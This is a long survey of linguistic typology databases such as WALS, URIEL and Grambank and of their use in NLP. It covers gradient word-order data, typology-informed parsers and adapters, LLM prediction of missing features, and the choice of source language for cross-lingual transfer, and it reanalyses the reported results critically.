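Baylor, Ploeger and Bjerva (2024), in *Multilingual Gradient Word-Order Typology from Universal Dependencies*, turned treebanks into a dataset of proportions. For each treebank, a program counts how often the noun comes before its adjective and how often it comes after. In French, *mon appartement ancien* ("my old flat") adds one to the first count and *mon cher ami* ("my dear friend") adds one to the second. The dataset covers 132 treebanks in 91 languages and has five features: the order of adjective and noun, numeral and noun, subject and verb, object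 and verb, and object and subject. (They match the adjective feature to Grambank's GB025, but that question concerns demonstratives such as *this*, according to Grammaticon's *What is the order of adnominal demonstrative and noun*. The right one is GB193.)

Baylor and colleagues then tried to predict these proportions from language vectors that two earlier projects had learned from text. They fitted a linear regression for each feature on about 40 languages and tested it on about 10 others. For comparison, they rounded each proportion to 0 or 1, as a database might, and fitted a logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes. They scored the results with *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

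Baylor and colleagues emphasize that the linear models did better on average than the logistic ones, but seven of the ten linear models scored below zero, as did all nine logistic models for which they report a score. A score below zero is worse than guessing the average. The best score was 0.25.

The test was too small to tell whether gradient features are hard to predict. On the numeral feature, one set of vectors gave the lowest *r*², −14, and the other gave the highest, 0.25, although their average squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.129 and 0.140. Since *r*² is 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the true values, the ten or so test languages that gave −14 must have had almost identical proportions, so even a moderate error gave a very low score. Where a language had several treebanks, the team picked one at random, so the "true" value for French could have been 0.34 or 0.72.

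Baylor and colleagues blame the databases' categories for the fact that typological features have improved language technology only slightly. Experiments with parsers and other models can test this explanation. In their 2023 paper, they also trained three language models to infer a language's WALS word-order class from its description on Wikipedia. The models were right for 52, 56 and 59 per cent of languages, against 52 per cent for always choosing the most common class. This fits their view, but weak models or vague articles would produce the same result.

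More such data are likely to appear. *Towards Corpus-Grounded Agentic LLMs for Multilingual Grammatical Analysis* (2025) describes language-model agents that extract the proportions of different word orders from treebanks, to complement the labels in WALS.

### What categories are for

For most languages the only source is a printed grammar, and a linguist can fill in a category from one. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) uses WALS to test models' linguistic knowledge partly because people have verified its labels, including those for many languages with little text. Levshina and colleagues keep labels such as "SVO" as convenient simplifications. They add that grammars have the same weaknesses as text collections. A grammar's statement about the dominant order may rest on a few sentences of one kind, and readers are less likely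 to know this than with a text collection.

Categories also make it easier to compare languages on the same feature. A proportion measured in Russian conversations is hard to compare with one measured in French legal texts, because the texts differ in genre as well as language. Baylor and colleagues recommend basing comparisons on parallel texts, but these exist for far fewer languages than grammars do, and most are translations.

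Some critics of typological categories misunderstand what the categories describe. Haspelmath, a typologist and co-editor of WALS, distinguishes the descriptive categories of individual languages from comparative concepts, which linguists define to compare languages. Linguists often use the same word, such as "ergative" or "relative clause", for both. A comparative concept has to apply to any language, so its definition usually relies on meaning.

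Linguists disagree about which noun, if any, is the subject of some sentences in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. In WALS, Dryer avoids the dispute by defining the subject as the participant that acts and the object as the one acted on. The verb normally comes first in Cebuano, followed by the one who acts, so he can class the language as VSO without settling how its grammar works. Similarly, his label for German, "no dominant order", describes the grammar poorly, because a rule determines the order, but it is correct under the feature's definition.

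Other typologists, starting with van der Auwera and Sahoo in 2015, have criticized Haspelmath's proposal, and many doubt that comparative concepts can be completely separate from the categories of individual languages. The distinction doesn't favour categorical data over numerical data, because someone who counts adjectives in treebanks also needs a definition of "adjective" that works for every language. As the flight questions show, including *twelfth* in that definition affects the count.

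Combining several features recovers some of the information that a single label omits. Baylor and colleagues cite Hungarian, which WALS lists as having no dominant order of subject, object and verb, while Wikipedia describes a neutral SVO order that changes with the topic of the sentence. According to WALS's *Order of Subject and Verb*, Hungarian lacks a dominant order only because both orders of object and verb are common, and a separate feature records that its subjects usually come before the verb. A program that reads only the feature for the order of all three would not distinguish Hungarian from a language with completely free order.

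For a few dozen well-documented languages, proportions from text contain more information than labels, provided that the texts are comparable. For the thousands of others, in practice there is at most a label, and often there is none.

### Filling the gaps

*Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) repeats the estimate that 87 per cent of the values in URIEL+ are missing. However, the paper's own version of the table has about 891,000 known values for 4,555 languages and 800 features, which implies that about 76 per cent are missing. The gaps are largest for languages with little data, the ones developers most hope to help with typology.

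URIEL's original method fills gaps by copying values from the most similar languages. URIEL+ also offers SoftImpute, which assumes that a small number of underlying patterns produced the whole table and fills each gap with the value that best fits those patterns. Other researchers have predicted features from part-of-speech counts, or from what multilingual models learned from translated texts, but many poorly described languages have no such data. Bjerva objected in 2024 that all these methods rely on correlations. They do well on features that are easy to predict but badly on unusual languages, which interest typologists most.

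Wang and colleagues gave the task to three large language models. They hid 1,200 known values, spread evenly over four kinds of feature and over languages with few, some and many known values. For each one, they told the model the language's name, family and region. They then added up to five known features that correlate with the missing one, the values of five related languages, and those of five languages spoken nearby. The score is an F-score averaged over the "yes" and "no" values:

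| Evidence in the prompt | Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, family and region | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| The same, with correlated features | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Correlated features and related languages | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Correlated features and nearby languages | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| All of these | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

SoftImpute scored 0.82, and always guessing each feature's most common value scored 0.65. Given only a language's name, family and region, even GPT-5.5 barely beat that baseline. GPT-5.5 and Gemma did slightly better without the related languages than with them.

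Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the models' reasoning, because a conventional classifier with the same kinds of evidence scored only 0.73. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the classifier received only the number of related and nearby languages with each value, while the prompts also listed each of those languages separately, with its other features and its closeness. On 180 of the questions, the majority vote of five annotators given the same prompts scored 0.99, while Llama, the best model, scored 0.92. The prompts therefore almost always contained enough evidence to find the answer.

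Linguists had already recorded all the test values, so the result is limited evidence about the real gaps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the missing values may be harder to predict and more unusual. The method cannot work for a language without documented relatives or neighbours. It also keeps URIEL's yes/no format, so even a perfect prediction for French adjectives would not show how much their order varies between speech and writing.

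Filling in a language's missing values from its relatives and neighbours is least reliable where the language differs from both. It also makes the language look more like them, so typological distances computed from the filled-in table partly repeat the family and geographic distances that URIEL already provides.

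## Experiments that give models typological information

Baylor and colleagues blame the databases' categories for the small gains that typological features have brought to language technology. Experiments that feed the features into models help to separate this explanation from other possible causes. Researchers have run such experiments since 2012, first with parsers and later with multilingual models such as mBERT and XLM-R. They mostly test on languages for which the model has no annotated training data, because a database could supply information that the model lacks about those languages.

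A model can use a typological vector simply to identify the language, because few languages have identical vectors. It can also use the vector to identify the language's family, because related languages have similar vectors, especially where URIEL has copied missing values from relatives. To show that typology itself helps, a method therefore has to beat a model that receives an arbitrary identifier for each language or, for languages absent from training, a label for a family or some other group. A method that combines components from several languages has to beat a combination with equal weights. It also has to beat a model that uses a little data in the target language, because a developer could annotate ten sentences instead.

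### Parsers that share settings by type

A dependency parser finds the head of each word, and researchers score it by the share of words whose head it gets right. The stricter labelled score also requires the right relation, such as "subject". A parser that trains on the part-of-speech tags of several languages and then parses a new one can learn conflicting patterns, since adjectives usually precede their nouns in English but follow them in Spanish. Choosing the most similar training language doesn't solve the problem, because a language can resemble different languages in different ways. Portuguese, for example, has prepositions like English but usually puts adjectives after the noun like Arabic.

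Naseem, Barzilay and Globerson (2012), in *Selective Sharing for Multilingual Dependency Parsing*, split the task in two. Their model first draws the set of words that depend on a head, for example two nouns and an adverb for a verb. It uses the same probabilities for every language, since verbs take nouns and adverbs everywhere. It then places each dependent to the left or right of the head, and here the probability depends on the language's values for six word-order features in WALS:

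> P(right) = exp(*s*ᵣ) / (exp(*s*ᵣ) + exp(*s*ₗ))

The scores *s*ᵣ and *s*ₗ are sums of learned weights, each for a combination such as "adjective, noun, language with the noun first". If that combination adds 2 to *s*ᵣ and 0 to *s*ₗ, the adjective goes to the right with a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Portuguese shares these weights with Arabic, and the ones for prepositions with English. This is close to Bender's proposal to use different settings for different language types.

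Naseem and colleagues tested the model on 17 languages, each time training on the treebanks of the others and on unannotated text in the target language. It attached 59.5 per cent of words correctly, against 53.6 per cent for the best earlier parser of this kind. Without the typological features it scored 56.9, which is 2.6 points lower. About 70 per cent of the gain from the features came from Turkish, Japanese and Basque, which all put the verb last. Turkish alone rose from 43.6 to 59.2, while Chinese fell by a point. A version that inferred a few hidden yes/no traits for each language, instead of using a database, scored 58.3, recovering more than half of the gain.

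The next year, Täckström, McDonald and Nivre (2013), in *Target Language Adaptation of Discriminative Transfer Parsers*, brought the idea to a stronger type of parser. They point out that two of the six features hardly matter in these data, because one has the same value in every language and the other differs only for Basque. They also warn against letting every feature influence every decision. English and French share a value for prepositions, and a parser that combined this value with everything else would make them share settings for adjectives too. In their parser, each feature therefore affects only the dependencies it describes. The table shows the average over 16 languages:

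| Parser | Correct heads (%) |
|---|---|
| No typology | 55.1 |
| WALS features, each for its own dependencies | 57.4 |
| The same, with detailed settings shared by languages with identical WALS values | 60.7 |
| The same, with detailed settings shared within language families | 62.0 |
| Naseem and colleagues' parser | 59.3 |

Grouping whole languages helped more than the individual features did, and grouping them by family worked best. About three quarters of the family version's lead over the WALS groups comes from Swedish, which rose from 48.8 to 63.5. One of the two families was "Altaic", which contained Japanese and Turkish. Many linguists reject that family, but both languages put the verb last, so the label still works as a typological group. The results are therefore weak evidence that family is more useful than type, but they show that a crude group label can help as much as a set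 of features.

### Typology as input to neural parsers

Researchers gave neural parsers a vector describing the language and let the network learn how to use it, because these parsers have no hand-written templates that link each typological feature to a particular decision. Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues (2016), in *Many Languages, One Parser*, trained one recurrent network on treebanks of seven European languages. They added a language vector to the representation of every word and every parsing step. The vector was either an arbitrary identifier for the language, five word-order features from WALS, or a full set of WALS features. They filled missing values in the full set with the average of closely related languages.

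The labelled score was 81.9 without a language vector, 83.5 with the identifier, 83.2 with word order and 82.5 with the full set. The standard deviation across repeated runs of the parser was about 0.2 points, so the identifier and the word-order features performed about equally well, and the full set did worse. This is expected for languages with large treebanks, because the network can learn from the annotated sentences how German differs from Swedish and needs only an indication of which language a sentence is in.

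Typological information is best tested on languages absent from training, because a language identifier carries no information about them. Ammar and colleagues report in a footnote that language vectors made parsing worse for languages without a treebank in preliminary experiments, and they left the vectors out of that part of the study. The network had been trained on vectors for only a few languages, all from one part of the world, which gave it little basis for using the vector of a new language.

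Other neural parsers did gain from typology, and Fisch, Guo and Barzilay (2019), in *Working Hard or Hardly Working*, set out to explain the mixed results. They trained a neural parser on 20 treebanks and tested it on 15 in other languages, using only part-of-speech tags. They described each language in one of three ways:

- **WALS features**, the word-order categories that Naseem and colleagues had used.
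- **Gradient corpus values**, which give the share of cases in which the head comes first for each of 32 grammatical relations. They come from a treebank of the target language, so a developer without one could not use them.
- **Surface statistics**, 2,380 numbers that a program computes from the sequence of part-of-speech tags, without any annotated structure.

For comparison, they also took the parser without typology and trained it further on ten annotated sentences of the target language. The table gives the percentage of correct heads for the average and for four of the languages:

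| | No typology | WALS | Gradient values | Surface statistics | Ten sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 72.3 |
| Japanese | 57.3 | 63.8 | 64.3 | 57.0 | 72.7 |
| Hungarian | 63.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 | 64.2 | 72.5 |
| Polish | 76.0 | 79.5 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Persian | 53.9 | 45.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 | 59.9 |

WALS features gave significant gains in 10 languages, and gradient values did so in 13. Ten sentences gave an average gain of 4.8 points, more than twice the gain from the best typological description. Fisch and colleagues also tried a version of selective sharing, in which typology directly adjusts the score of each possible dependency, but this version scored only 67.8.

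To find out how the parser used the WALS features, Fisch and colleagues sorted the languages into five clusters by their WALS vectors and gave the parser only each language's cluster. This removed all information about individual features, but accuracy fell by only 0.56 points. They interpret this to mean that the parser uses typology to sort languages into coarse groups and then treats each language like the others in its group, rather than learning what "verb last" or "prepositions" means and combining the two for a language that has both.

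Persian puts the object before the verb, as Japanese does, but has prepositions, as English does. A parser that combined features could learn each word order from the training languages that share it. With WALS features, the parser instead lost almost nine points on Persian, which lies far from the centre of its cluster. On average, the parser did better on languages in compact clusters than on isolated ones.

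Cluster membership explains only about two thirds of the benefit of WALS features, which had added about 1.5 points, because the loss with clusters was 0.56. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remains.

They suggest two reasons why the parser doesn't learn to combine features. One is that 20 training languages give it only 20 examples of how a vector relates to a grammar. To supply more, they added 8,820 artificial treebanks from an existing project, which had reordered the sentences of real treebanks to follow the word order of other languages. The parser without typology improved to 68.5, and the one with WALS-style features scored 69.2, so the added variety narrowed the gap. The artificial languages may be too unnatural for this test to be conclusive.

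The other reason is that the parser may already get the same information from the sentences. Fisch and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a language's WALS values from the parser's internal representation of one sentence. For the order of adjective and noun, it was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for always choosing the most common value. Over six features it averaged 91 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the same baseline. Fisch and colleagues do not say whether the test sentences came from languages the probe had not trained on. If they did not, the probe may have learned to recognize each language and recall its values.

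Fisch and colleagues also tested whether typological similarity predicts how well parsers transfer between languages. For each test language, they found the best single training language by trying them all, then checked whether it was among the nearest languages by typology. With WALS vectors, the best training language was the nearest neighbour for 13 per cent of test languages and among the nearest five for 60 per cent. With gradient values, the figures were 27 and 67 per cent. With surface statistics, the best training language was among the nearest five for only 27 per cent, about what random choice from 20 languages would give. Typological similarity is therefore often a poor basis for grouping languages in a parser.

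This study also tests Baylor and colleagues' explanation. Replacing the WALS values with the dominant order in each treebank, which removes errors in the database, raised accuracy by only 0.21 points. Gradient values did half a point better than WALS on average. They also describe many more relations than the WALS features do and come from the same kind of text as the test sentences, so not all of that gain comes from using a scale instead of categories. Better features would help this parser, but less than ten annotated sentences would.

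### Adapters generated from typology

Researchers have also used typological vectors to produce the weights of the network itself. In 2019 Ponti and colleagues generated a model's full set of parameters from URIEL vectors. Later methods generate only adapters, small trainable modules that developers insert into a frozen multilingual model to fit it to a task or language. Developers had usually trained a separate adapter for each one. Üstün, Bisazza and colleagues (2020), in *UDapter*, trained a generator that computes the adapter from a language vector:

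> adapter weights = *W* · *l*

Here *l* is a list of 32 numbers, which a small network computes from the 289 URIEL features, and *W* is a matrix that all languages share. Suppose *l* had only two numbers, (1, 0) for Japanese and (0, 1) for English. The adapter for Japanese would then be the first column of *W*, and the adapter for English would be the second. The adapter for a new language with *l* = (0.7, 0.3) would be 0.7 times the Japanese adapter plus 0.3 times the English one.

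Üstün and colleagues built a parser on mBERT, trained it on 13 varied languages and tested it on those and on 30 others with little or no annotated data. The table gives labelled scores:

| Parser | 13 training languages | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| A separate parser for each language | 86.0 | – |
| One parser, no language information | 83.0 | 35.3 |
| One parser, the same adapters for all languages | 85.0 | 32.9 |
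| Generated adapters, language vectors learned from scratch | 87.1 | 9.0 |
| Generated adapters, vectors from URIEL | 87.3 | 36.5 |

(The text gives the plain parser's score on the other languages once as 36.3, but the table and the 1.2-point difference reported elsewhere both point to 35.3.)

For languages in training, typology again made almost no difference, since vectors learned from scratch did as well. For languages not seen in training, the parser with typological features scored 36.5, which is 1.2 points above a plain parser that uses no language vectors. The gain was statistically significant in 16 of the 30 languages. Üstün and colleagues call the features crucial for these languages because the score falls to 9.0 without them, but that score comes from a parser that had no vector for a new language and used the average of the 13 it had learned. Those vectors were not arranged by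 linguistic similarity, with Arabic far from Hebrew, so their average was close to meaningless.

Üstün and colleagues also tried giving a new language the learned vector of a relative, which is a kind of family label. This did worse than both the URIEL vectors and the plain parser in all ten languages with a reported score. The experiment therefore shows that URIEL vectors make generated adapters usable for new languages. They did not train a generator that received only a family or cluster label in place of the 289 features, which would show whether the individual features matter.

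Their generator learned from only 13 languages and produced adapters only for parsing. In *MAD-G*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) trained a generator on the Wikipedias of 95 languages, chosen for diversity, by having the model predict hidden words. This training needs no annotation, and the resulting language adapters work with any task. For example, a developer can train a task adapter on top of the English adapter, then replace the English adapter with one generated for the target language.

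Ansell and colleagues report that the generated adapters remain competitive with adapters trained separately for each language, and that fine-tuning is about 50 times as efficient. The clearest benefits were in recognizing names in African languages with little data. Training a generated adapter on text in its own language improved transfer further. The typological vector is therefore an efficient starting point for a language with some text, and it matters most for languages where even unannotated text is scarce.

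### Typology as a training objective

Developers can also train a model to predict typological information instead of giving it that information as input. Bjerva and Augenstein (2021), in *Does Typological Blinding Impede Cross-Lingual Sharing?*, did this and also trained a model to lose typological information. They suspected that explicit features help so little because models learn the same information from text. If so, removing it should hurt performance more than adding it helps.

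One experiment used gradient reversal to hide typological information from mBERT. A classifier attached to mBERT learns to predict a WALS feature, such as the order of subject, object and verb. Ordinarily, training adjusts both the classifier and the model to improve the prediction. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adjustment that reaches the model, so training improves the classifier while changing mBERT in ways that make the prediction worse.

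Their model also learns a number for each pair of languages that controls how much the two share. They ran it on up to 40 languages and four tasks. The table shows part-of-speech tagging and the inference test XNLI, where accuracy was 86.8 and 65.1 per cent respectively with no features hidden or predicted.

| WALS features | Tagging, hidden | Tagging, predicted | Inference, hidden | Inference, predicted |
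|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (33) | 85.3 | 87.0 | 64.2 | 65.3 |
| Morphology (8) | 85.0 | 87.2 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Sound systems (15) | 86.7 | 86.7 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Language family | 86.1 | 87.0 | 64.7 | 65.3 |

As expected, hiding morphology lowered the tagging score by 1.8 points, and training the model to predict it raised the score by 0.4. Without intervention, how much two languages shared correlated at 0.43 with how similar their treebanks are. Hiding word order lowered this correlation to 0.31, and training the model to predict word order raised it to 0.52. Bjerva and Augenstein call the loss of performance severe, which is a strong word for less than two points.

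A model that cannot tell languages apart would also score worse, so the lower scores might have nothing to do with typology. Bjerva and Augenstein reply that they hid only one kind of feature at a time, which should leave the model able to identify the language. Their results for sound systems support this. Fifteen features of a language's sounds do much to identify it, yet hiding them lowered scores by 0.1 points or less in these two tasks. However, they do not evaluate in detail how well the classifiers predicted the features, so readers cannot tell how much information the reversal removed.

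In 2024 the prediction objective became a method in its own right. Adilazuarda, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *LinguAlchemy*, trained mBERT and XLM-R on ordinary classification tasks and added a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

> total loss = λ₁ · (task loss) + λ₂ · ‖*Z* − *U*‖²

*U* is the URIEL vector of the sentence's language and *Z* is the model's representation of the sentence, converted to the same length. The last term is averaged over the training examples. If the first four values for English are (1, 0, 1, 0) and the model produces (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2), the squared differences are 0.04, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to a penalty of 0.25. Sentences from languages with similar vectors end up with similar representations. Since the vectors are needed only in training, the finished model can process a sentence without knowing its language.

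The tests covered the classification of users' requests to a voice assistant (the MASSIVE dataset) and of African news articles (MasakhaNews). Adilazuarda and colleagues grouped the languages by how much data they have. The table shows accuracy before and after adding the penalty:

| | mBERT, MASSIVE | XLM-R, MASSIVE | mBERT, MasakhaNews | XLM-R, MasakhaNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 48.4 → 66.9 | 78.2 → 80.9 | 46.3 → 72.7 | 47.9 → 79.3 |
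| Medium-resource | 56.0 → 64.4 | 80.3 → 80.2 | 42.9 → 64.4 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| High-resource | 79.7 → 66.8 | 86.8 → 80.9 | 77.9 → 73.7 | 68.1 → 73.8 |

These are by far the largest gains in this line of work, but they come with losses of up to 13 points for high-resource languages. Adilazuarda and colleagues nevertheless write that the method "upholds robust performance" in those languages. By Bender's standard of nearly equal scores, mBERT became much more language-independent on MASSIVE, even though it served users of high-resource languages less well.

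Their own comparison of different vectors makes it doubtful that typology produced the gains. mBERT's accuracy was 66.41 per cent with syntactic features and 66.14 with only a language's geographical location, expressed as its distances from fixed points on the Earth. XLM-R reached 80.80 with the best combination of features and 80.16 with location alone. Location is partly a guide to a language's family and its contact with other languages, but it also identifies the language. The comparison doesn't include a run with an arbitrary vector for each language, which would separate these possibilities.

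Khan and colleagues repeated the LinguAlchemy experiments with vectors from URIEL+, a better database, but this also made little difference. For example, one of the scores on MasakhaNews rose from 76.13 to 76.43.

### Averaging existing adapters

Training an adapter for every language is expensive, and generating one requires training a generator. Accou and Poelman (2026), in *Typologically Informed Parameter Aggregation*, published a method in January 2026 that requires no training. TIPA, as they call it, averages adapters that other people have already trained, giving more weight to languages that are typologically closer to the target. If *d*ₛ is the URIEL+ distance between the target and source language *s*, its weight is

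> *w*ₛ = exp(1 − *d*ₛ) / Σ exp(1 − *d*)

where the sum runs over all the source languages. For three languages at distances 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6:

| Distance | exp(1 − *d*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.49 | 0.27 |

TIPA then averages the adapters parameter by parameter. If a parameter is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 in the three adapters, its new value is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.2 − 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.24. Equal weights would give 0.20.

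Accou and Poelman tested TIPA with XLM-R on five tasks and 234 languages, only 31 of which had adapters of their own. Each task adapter trained on English alone. The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100:

| | All | Names | Parts of speech | Cause and effect (COPA) | Question answering | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of languages | 234 | 136 | 80 | 11 | 12 | 176 |
| Fine-tuning on English only | 45.0 | 39.0 | 38.9 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 61.2 |
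| The language's own adapter, or the nearest one | 45.4 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 52.0 | 72.1 | 56.5 |
| English adapter plus the nearest one | 50.1 | 49.3 | 46.9 | 50.3 | 72.5 | 61.6 |
| Equal average of all adapters | 43.1 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 54.3 |
| TIPA | 54.1 | 51.3 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 72.9 | 63.4 |

TIPA has the highest overall score, 54.1 against 50.1 for the best baseline, which also uses typology by adding the English adapter to the typologically nearest one. The two tie on part-of-speech tagging. The exception to TIPA's lead is COPA, a task of picking the likelier cause or effect from two options, where ordinary fine-tuning does best. Random guessing would score 50 on COPA, so none of the methods learned much there.

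The overall lead of 4.0 points is larger than the lead on any single task, where the widest is 2.0. Accou and Poelman say they weight the tasks by their number of languages, but applying that to the five task scores gives 56.2 for TIPA and 54.8 for the best baseline, a lead of about 1.4 points. The gap between the reported and recalculated leads probably comes from the choice of languages. A table in the appendix shows that 54.1 is the score of a variant that uses syntactic distances, which URIEL+ has for only 207 of the 234 languages, and the missing ones tend to have the least data. If the baseline's average covers all 234, TIPA benefits from skipping difficult languages.

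The same table suggests that TIPA's score for each task comes from whichever variant did best on it. The variants differ in the type of distance and in whether they use all the adapters or only the nearest. Morphological distance worked best for the name and part-of-speech tasks, and syntactic distance for the topic task. *Modality Matching Matters* (Ng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains in transfer when the type of distance suits the task. But choosing the variant by its test score favours TIPA over baselines that had only one version each.

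TIPA beats equal weights by 11.0 points in the table, though the text gives 6.7. The weights themselves are unlikely to be the reason. Distances run from 0 to 1, so the nearest language can count at most e (about 2.7) times as much as the most distant one. In the examples that Accou and Poelman print, the adapters contribute almost equally. The three largest shares for Afrikaans are 0.215 for German, 0.206 for Estonian and 0.195 for Icelandic, while equal weights over five adapters would be 0.2 each. Typology seems to help mainly by selecting a few adapters. An equal average of the same five would test this. For parsers, Søgaard and Wulff weighted source languages by typology in 2012 and, according to Täckström and colleagues, found no significant improvement over equal weights.

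### Large generative models

All the systems above are parsers or models of the mBERT and XLM-R generation, which classify or label text. Accou and Poelman also made preliminary attempts with the generative models Gemma and Qwen and with LoRA, which adapts a model by training small additions to its weights. They report only that the results were not strong, and suggest that their method may depend on the architecture.

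Researchers can also use typology after a large model has produced its output. The 2026 paper on reranking translations argues that language models favour analytic and fusional languages. It uses typology to choose among a model's candidate translations into languages with little data, which leaves the model unchanged.

Other recent work, like that of Wang and colleagues, does the reverse, using large models to fill in the databases. In *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026), agents assigned typological values to languages, and nearly all the models did substantially better with a reference grammar. Given only example sentences with word-by-word glosses, they did worse than with a grammar but better than with no material. Adding the examples to the grammar brought no significant improvement.

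Large models often cannot state a language's typological values, so a prompt containing them would often give the model new information. This might not improve its translations or answers, because a model may follow a language's word order correctly without being able to name it. A test could give the model the correct values in one run and those of an unrelated language in another, and compare both with a prompt that uses the same number of tokens for translated example sentences.

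## Studies of typological distance as a predictor of transfer

A developer who wants a part-of-speech tagger for a language without labelled data can train one on another language, the source, and apply it unchanged, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. De Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, trained XLM-R to tag parts of speech in each of 65 source languages and tested every version on 105 target languages. Accuracy averaged 94.1 per cent when source and target were the same and 57.4 per cent when they differed, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Romanian was the best source on average (67.2 per cent), and English, the usual choice, came 19th (62.4).

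A developer with no labelled test sentences in the target language cannot measure which source language transfers best to it. Researchers therefore measure transfer to target languages that have such sentences and check whether something known in advance, such as typological distance, would have predicted the results. Some studies correlate distance with the accuracy scores, and others rank the source languages by distance and compare that ranking with the ranking by accuracy.

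### Ranking three sources

Suppose a developer has treebanks for languages A, B and C and wants a parser for a fourth language. The numbers are invented, and the overall distance is the average of the other three:

| Source | Syntax | Sounds | Ancestry | Overall | Parsing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 44 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 |

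A developer who chooses the source language by syntactic distance will pick A, the best source. If they use overall distance instead, they will pick B, a related language with similar sounds but different word order, and score 6 points lower, a loss of 12 per cent of the best score.

Most ranking studies use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives the most weight to the top of the list:

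> DCG = Σ (2^γ − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *i* is a source's position in the predicted ranking, and γ is 3 for the actual best source, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. The true order, A, B, C, gives the maximum DCG, 7/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 = 9.39, and NDCG is the predicted ranking's DCG divided by this maximum. Syntactic distance ranks the sources A, C, B, which gives an NDCG of 9.13/9.39 = 0.97. Overall distance ranks them B, C, A, which gives 7.13/9.39 = 0.76, a poor result because the worst possible order of three sources gives 0.68. In studies with dozens of sources, only the best few have a γ above 0, so a ranking that misses them all scores 0.

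### Early studies

*Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents LangRank, a program that learns to rank source languages from earlier transfer experiments. It combines 100 small decision trees, which use URIEL distances and statistics such as dataset size and the share of words two datasets have in common. Lin and colleagues held out each target language in turn and compared LangRank with rankings by a single measure. The table gives NDCG for the top three sources, multiplied by 100. Entity linking means matching a name in a text to its entry in an English knowledge base.

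| Ranking by | Translation | Entity linking | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 28.6 | 30.7 | 13.4 | 52.3 |
| Family tree | 24.2 | 50.9 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Geography | 15.1 | 49.5 | 15.7 | 46.4 |
| Syntactic distance | 14.8 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| Overall feature distance | 10.1 | 47.5 | 5.7 | 13.9 |
| LangRank, URIEL distances only | 32.6 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 59.6 |
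| LangRank, everything | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

For parsing, syntactic distance predicted transfer better than overall distance did, but geographic distance and word overlap were much better predictors than either. For translation from Azerbaijani, overall distance ranked Arabic as the best language to transfer from, although it was actually the 32nd best. The best was Turkish, a close relative of Azerbaijani.

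Similarity can also matter less than the amount of data. Among transfer languages for translating Bengali to English, Hungarian and Turkish ranked first and second, while Hindi ranked only 27th. Lin and colleagues suggest that Hungarian and Turkish helped many languages because they had large datasets. The models trained on Bengali and the transfer language together, so the transfer data served partly as extra training in producing English.

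Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *From Zero to Hero*, trained mBERT and XLM-R for each task on English alone and tested them on at most 14 other languages per task. With mBERT, syntactic similarity to English correlated with the score at 0.92 for parsing and 0.90 for tagging, while the amount of target-language text in mBERT's pretraining data correlated at 0.79 and 0.47. For question answering, the amount of text was the better predictor, at 0.89 against 0.84 for syntactic similarity.

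These correlations compare target languages, so they don't tell a developer which source to choose. A target can score badly because its test sentences are long or its annotators followed different conventions. Lauscher and colleagues also found that similarity in sound systems was often the best predictor for XLM-R, with a correlation of 0.85 for question answering. XLM-R reads only text, so something that accompanies similar sounds, or chance among so few languages, probably produced this result. (Their results for parsing, tagging and name recognition also list exactly the same losses for Hindi and Hebrew with both models, so one set is probably a copying error.)

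De Vries and colleagues varied both the source and target languages and jointly estimated the effects of several factors on tagging accuracy. Accuracy was 19.2 points higher if XLM-R had already been trained on text in the target language. It was 12.7 points lower for languages with the least similar basic vocabulary than for those with the most similar. A shared language family added 6.8 points, a shared script 1.4, and the same order of subject, object and verb only 1.3. Word order probably matters more than this, because languages with similar vocabulary usually have similar grammar too, and the estimate for each factor includes only what the others don't explain.

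### Typology, data and architecture

Dataset size varied between sources in LangRank's experiments. Rice, Marashian and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture*, limited all 18 of their sources to 2,000 sentences. They trained part-of-speech taggers of three kinds and then a separate ranker for each kind. An LSTM tagger also received 500 sentences in the target language, while XLM-R and mBERT received none. The rankers used either a single distance for syntax and one each for two kinds of sound feature, or the full list of features that source and target share. All of them also used family and geographic distance. The table gives NDCG for the top five sources, with syntactic features from Grambank:

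| Information for the ranker | LSTM | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.447 | 0.574 | 0.638 |
| Full features | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.692 |
| Distances and dataset statistics | 0.768 | 0.826 | 0.653 |
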